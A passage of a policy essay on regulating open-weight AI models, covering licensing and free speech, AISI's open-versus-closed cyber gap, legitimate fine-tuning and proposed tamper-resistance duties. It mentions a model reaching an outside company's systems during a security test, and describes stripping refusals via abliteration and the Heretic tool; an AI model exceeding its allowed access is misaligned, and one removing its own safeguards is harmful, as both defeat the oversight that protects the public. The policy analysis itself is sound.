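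Opponents of licensing weights make the same argument. They say that a developer that publishes a model is communicating its research results, and that a law such as the MONITOR Act would make it ask permission first. Another appeals court also treated code as speech in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody can learn what a developer thinks by reading billions of numbers. Researchers do study weights, and publication helps them, but most people download a model to use it. The government could rely on *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it online.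 The judges reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. The *Junger* court also said that judges should consider what code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it.

*Corley* doesn't settle the matter, because that order dealt with one program after a trial, while a licensing law would make every covered developer wait for permission before publishing. Courts have allowed broadcast licensing because radio frequencies are scarce, a reason that doesn't apply to weights. A licensing law would have a better chance if it covered only models with specific dangerous abilities, required the regulator to decide by a fixed deadline, and let developers appeal quickly to a judge. The Future of Life Institute's approach would avoid the prior-restraint problem, since a developer could publish without permission, though the developer could still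 argue that the prospect of ruinous damages discourages lawful speech.

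## What open-source users and the public would gain and lose

A tampered AI model could do far more harm than a reprogrammed home router, so the public would gain more from an effective lock. Users would also lose more from a lock that works badly, because many of them choose open-weight models in order to change them.

### How the harms compare

Radio interference can be dangerous. In San Juan, it hid weather from forecasters watching for wind shear. But a transmitter affects only radios within its range, investigators can trace its signal, and the interference stops when somebody switches the transmitter off.

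Someone who misuses a downloaded model can be anywhere and gives off no signal to trace. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an "uncensored" model about the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower, and another on a cybercrime forum who wanted a model's help with scam calls. These are anecdotes, and good figures are hard to get because the models run on private computers.

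The worst cases are still forecasts. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei worried that capable models might let people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. Supporters of open weights accept part of the concern. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a Microsoft open letter signed by more than 250 organisations, concedes that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse".

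This strengthens the case for a duty before release, because action afterwards achieves little. The FCC ends interference by making a company correct its transmitters, but when the police arrest someone who misused an altered model, the model remains available to everyone else.

Because one person can alter a model and share the copy with everyone, a safeguard has to withstand the most skilled person who tries to remove it, for as long as the model remains dangerous.

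Trained refusals fall far short of that standard. NPR reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration removes a model's ability to refuse by changing its weights. A free program called Heretic does this automatically, sometimes within minutes, after the user types two lines of instructions.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

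The UK's AI Security Institute published the most detailed public comparison of open and closed models in computer security, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. The higher figure comes from simulated networks in which the model had to carry out a long attack alone. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

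AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because there are only a few and the networks had no human defenders. Its testers also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so AISI may have slightly overestimated the gap. The estimate doesn't cover biology. It also doesn't show how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 whose gains in cyber ability were among the largest AISI had measured.

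The gap between closed and open-weight models gives defenders a head start. If a closed model learns to find a new class of software flaw in January, an open-weight model could do the same between May and August, on AISI's estimate. Until then, defenders can use the closed model to find and repair the flaws. But a locked router won't be repaired if its maker has abandoned it, no matter how much time defenders have.

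Tamper-resistant safeguards could delay attackers, but only until another developer publishes an equally capable model without them. If that happens in six months, a safeguard that lasts for two years delays attackers by only six months.

Open models are also much cheaper to run, which helps defenders as well as criminals. AISI put the cost of one long network attack at about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

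### Legitimate reasons to change a model

*Adapting a model to a language or trade.* Researchers at the Tokyo Institute of Technology made the Swallow models by training Meta's Llama 2 further on Japanese text. A project like this uses far more text than an attacker needs to remove a model's refusals. A safeguard that resists further training in general would therefore obstruct the Japanese project more than the attack. A business that trains a model on its trade's documents would have the same problem to a lesser degree.

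*Correcting excessive refusals.* Developers set refusals for millions of people they don't know, and their models sometimes refuse harmless requests. Forward Future's *The Refusal Nobody Tests For* describes how its writer lost access to a hosted model mid-task and saw others complain that they had been moved off Anthropic's Fable 5 for asking about mitochondria. Those users couldn't change the company's filter, but users of an open-weight model can often train unwanted refusals away. DeepSeek V4-Pro also occasionally refused reverse-engineering tasks from AISI's testers, who got past the refusals by asking again.

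Abliteration, the easiest tool for removing refusals, is crude. A biologist who uses it to get answers about mitochondria also gets a model that will answer questions about explosives. A developer could reduce demand for such tools by refusing fewer harmless requests. It could also keep knowledge of the most dangerous subjects out of the model, so that users could adjust refusals elsewhere without gaining much dangerous help.

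*Safety research.* AISI says some of its work, including its Model Transparency team's, requires access to weights. The tamper-resistance experiments described earlier also depended on researchers being able to fine-tune models and break their safeguards. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* argues that open-weight models can, all else equal, reduce the danger from much more powerful future systems by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of AI. A lock that kept out researchers as well as attackers would reduce that benefit.

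Companies pay security testers to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya counts authorised security testing among the legitimate professional uses of open models. In the NPR report, Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says models without guardrails can help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals.

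The industry letter goes further, arguing that open models broaden defence. Amodei replies that wide access may help attackers more, especially in biology. Neither supports the general claim with figures, and whether attackers or defenders benefit more probably depends on the field, since a software company can release a fix in days while a vaccine takes much longer.

A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma's *Untangling AI Openness* cites a study in which Meta's Llama 3.1 suggested diagnoses for complex cases from a Boston teaching hospital about as well as leading closed models did. A 2024 NTIA report also listed confidentiality among the benefits of open models. Private local use often requires no change to the weights, so a safeguard inside them would not interfere with it, though a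 system that needed permission from a remote server each time it started might.

### Who would bear the cost

Large developers could afford to filter their data and hire testers, but smaller ones would find it harder. If an independent test of tamper resistance cost $500,000, it would add 0.5% to the cost of a $100 million training run and 50% to the cost of a $1 million one. A volunteer who spent $500 renting a graphics chip would pay a thousand times as much for the test as for the model.

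Volunteers could also break the rule without knowing it, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. If every published version needed its own certificate, most volunteers would stop publishing, and users would lose the specialised models that companies have no commercial reason to make.

California has already had to amend a law that overlooked volunteers. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) recounts that the state's 2025 Digital Age Assurance Act required operating-system providers to ask for a user's age when setting up an account and pass an age range to apps. That suits Apple or Microsoft, but volunteers maintain some versions of Linux that have no central accounts. The law also seemed to make people responsible even if they had only contributed code. California later exempted anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets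 recipients copy, redistribute and modify it, and Colorado did something similar.

The same exemption would defeat a duty on open-weight models, since many of the models the duty is meant to cover have licences of this kind. Slater also describes the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which largely exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity. That exemption would be no better here, because publishing an abliterated model for free is not commercial activity.

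The rules would be more useful if they depended on what a person knowingly did to the safeguards. The original developer would have to test its model before release. A volunteer who fine-tuned it for Japanese poetry would have no duty to test, but one who deliberately removed its protection against helping with biological weapons and published the result would be responsible for doing so. This would spare most hobbyists, though a few would lie about their purpose.

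### The dispute of July 2026

These losses became a subject of national debate after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

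In the industry letter published on 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies argued that open weights spread access to AI, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one provider. They opposed "premature restrictions" and asked the government to pay for computing power and shared research tools instead. They supported protections against "real and demonstrated harms", but that standard would be hard to apply to a pandemic because the harm would be demonstrated too late to prevent it.

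The companies had commercial reasons to sign. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reported that none of the first 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, although Meta had begun offering its closed Muse Spark 1.1 model to outside developers two weeks earlier. OpenAI and Google, which do sell closed frontier models, joined within days.

Anthropic did not sign. Amodei wrote on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because people who want to build weapons are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Instead, he asked for tighter limits on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable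 models, open or closed. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

Critics thought these measures would amount to a ban in practice. Masnick, in the Techdirt article *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Most of the criticism concerned distillation. Masnick asked what a crackdown on distillation would add to safety if tests catch dangerous abilities wherever they came from. Masnick accepted that testing matters but warned that requiring it by law could turn it into expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a related worry that treating distillation as theft could restrict even independently developed open models.

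David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to the regulator itself. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes him comparing it to the American offices that issue driving licences. Sacks predicted long queues for approval and a disadvantage against China, which he said would not adopt the same rules. Amodei had acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thought China might cooperate on biological weapons because it has the same interest in preventing them. Sacks's objection becomes much stronger if China does not cooperate.

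Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, by contrast objected in Tech Policy Press that the government's voluntary safety reviews apparently left out open-weight models. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had reached an outside company's systems during a security test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy saw no reason to exempt a model from testing because its developer had decided to publish it. He also wanted the government to ban models that fail, and expected a ban to drive them underground, where ordinary companies would avoid them. That would help prevent accidents at those companies, but the criminals Amodei worries about are the people most willing to seek out banned models.

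The programmer who blogs as antirez considers open weights the mildest AI risk and expects the first serious incident to happen inside a frontier lab during testing. The Muse Spark incident fits that prediction. But a company can shut down a model in its own lab, so lab accidents may be easier to stop than misuse of published weights, even if they come first.

### Whether a strict duty would end open releases

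Nobel and colleagues point to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required safety certifications and continuing duties after release, which open-weight developers could not satisfy because they cannot repair every copy of a model or prevent its misuse. Nobel and colleagues conclude that such schemes would in practice rule out open release of some frontier models.

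A strict duty of tamper resistance, like the strict reading of the EU's Measure 5.1, would block the open release of any model that is dangerous without its safeguards. For those models, the critics are right that compulsory testing amounts to a ban if a failed test blocks release. Amodei's July post leaves open what should happen after a failure. A model that remains fairly harmless after tampering could still pass, so the duty would not end open releases. Its effect would depend on how many of the best open models are dangerous without safeguards, and that number will probably grow as they improve.

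A legal duty might also make some releases possible. A developer that holds back a model because of what it knows about virology could leave out that knowledge, have the model tested with its refusals removed, and publish it with more confidence. OpenAI did something like this with gpt-oss without being legally required to, so the example shows that testing is compatible with open release but doesn't show that a law would lead to more releases.

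Safety is only one reason companies keep their weights private. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that the leading labs don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. The labs also earn money by selling access. Better safeguards would not change either reason, so they would probably lead to few extra releases unless companies got something in return.

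### Rewards for safer open models

The leading labs want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against theft and other security threats. The Manhattan Institute proposes requiring them, in return for this safe harbor, to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers could then plan products around future American models instead of waiting for occasional releases. The safe harbor would not shield the labs from lawsuits over misuse of the weights.

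Hedlin would rather use public money, through an advance market commitment. The government would promise to buy or reward frontier open-weight models that met set standards for performance and safety, and would pay only on delivery. Hedlin thinks this would take tens of billions of dollars, partly because some open-weight labs struggle to raise capital when they give their main product away. Federal agencies would also favour secure American open models when they needed to customise a model or run it themselves, and closed labs could sell open labs the right to distil their models.

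Both proposals still need a test of whether a model is safe enough, and *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted safety standards across developers and jurisdictions. But a difficult test is less of a threat to users when it is tied to a reward. The government could offer a large payment for a model that resists a million steps of hostile fine-tuning, a target that may be out of reach for years. If everyone failed, the government would pay nothing and nobody would lose the right to publish a model, whereas a legal duty to meet the same target could stop releases.

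Rewards cannot stop a careless developer from publishing a dangerous model, so they are better suited to improving safeguards than to preventing a catastrophe. A government that wants to do both might combine rewards with a narrow duty.

### Narrower duties

Legislators could limit what users lose by restricting which models a tamper-resistance requirement covers, which harms it addresses, when developers may publish, or who must follow it.

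| Design | Who loses little | Who loses most | Main gap in protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only above a capability threshold | Users of small and older models | Users who need the best open models | Models just below the threshold |
| Only for named harms | Almost everyone outside those subjects | Researchers in those subjects | Harms that the law does not name |
| Staged release | People who can use a hosted version | People who need private local use at once | Misuse after full release |
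| Exemption for approved researchers | Staff of recognised institutions | Independent researchers and volunteers | Leaks from exempt users |

A capability threshold would spare most hobbyists and start-ups at first. If legislators set it at the cyber ability of today's best closed model, open-weight models would begin to reach it in four to seven months, assuming AISI's estimate still held. A fixed threshold would cover more of them every year. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommends a tiered approach, in which evaluators judge whether models at each capability level are safe to release under current conditions. For instance, the regulator could raise the cybersecurity threshold if defenders had fixed the flaws that such a model could find.

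Any approval system also needs limits on the regulator. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that a licensing system should include free-speech protections even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Fixed deadlines and quick appeals might help such a law survive a court challenge, and they would also shorten the approval queues that Sacks fears.

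Specifying which harms safeguards must prevent would probably save users the most trouble. A duty limited to biological weapons would leave translation, programming and nearly all business fine-tuning unaffected. Data filtering also gives developers a workable way to meet that duty. People who study infectious diseases would lose the most. Security testers and criminals would both keep their tools, so the public would have to rely on faster software repairs for protection against cyberattacks.

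Staged release makes users wait longer for a model's weights. A developer might first offer the model on its own servers with filters, then give the weights to selected testers, and publish them some months later. If an open model is already five months behind the frontier and its developer waits three more, defenders get eight months to prepare instead of five. The delay is wasted if a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. It also does little to protect against biological weapons if preparing a defence takes years.

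An exemption for approved researchers would let laboratories study a version of the model that has no safeguards, or one that has knowledge the public version lacks. But somebody would have to decide who qualifies, and a university applicant would prove good intentions more easily than a volunteer working alone. There is also a serious risk that the model would leak, as Meta's first LLaMA model did.

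Researchers need a separate exemption for publishing their attacks. TamperBench automates the removal of safeguards to measure how well they resist it, while Heretic does so to give people unrestricted models. A law that banned tampering tools could easily apply to both. Regulators would depend on published attacks to learn which safeguards no longer work.
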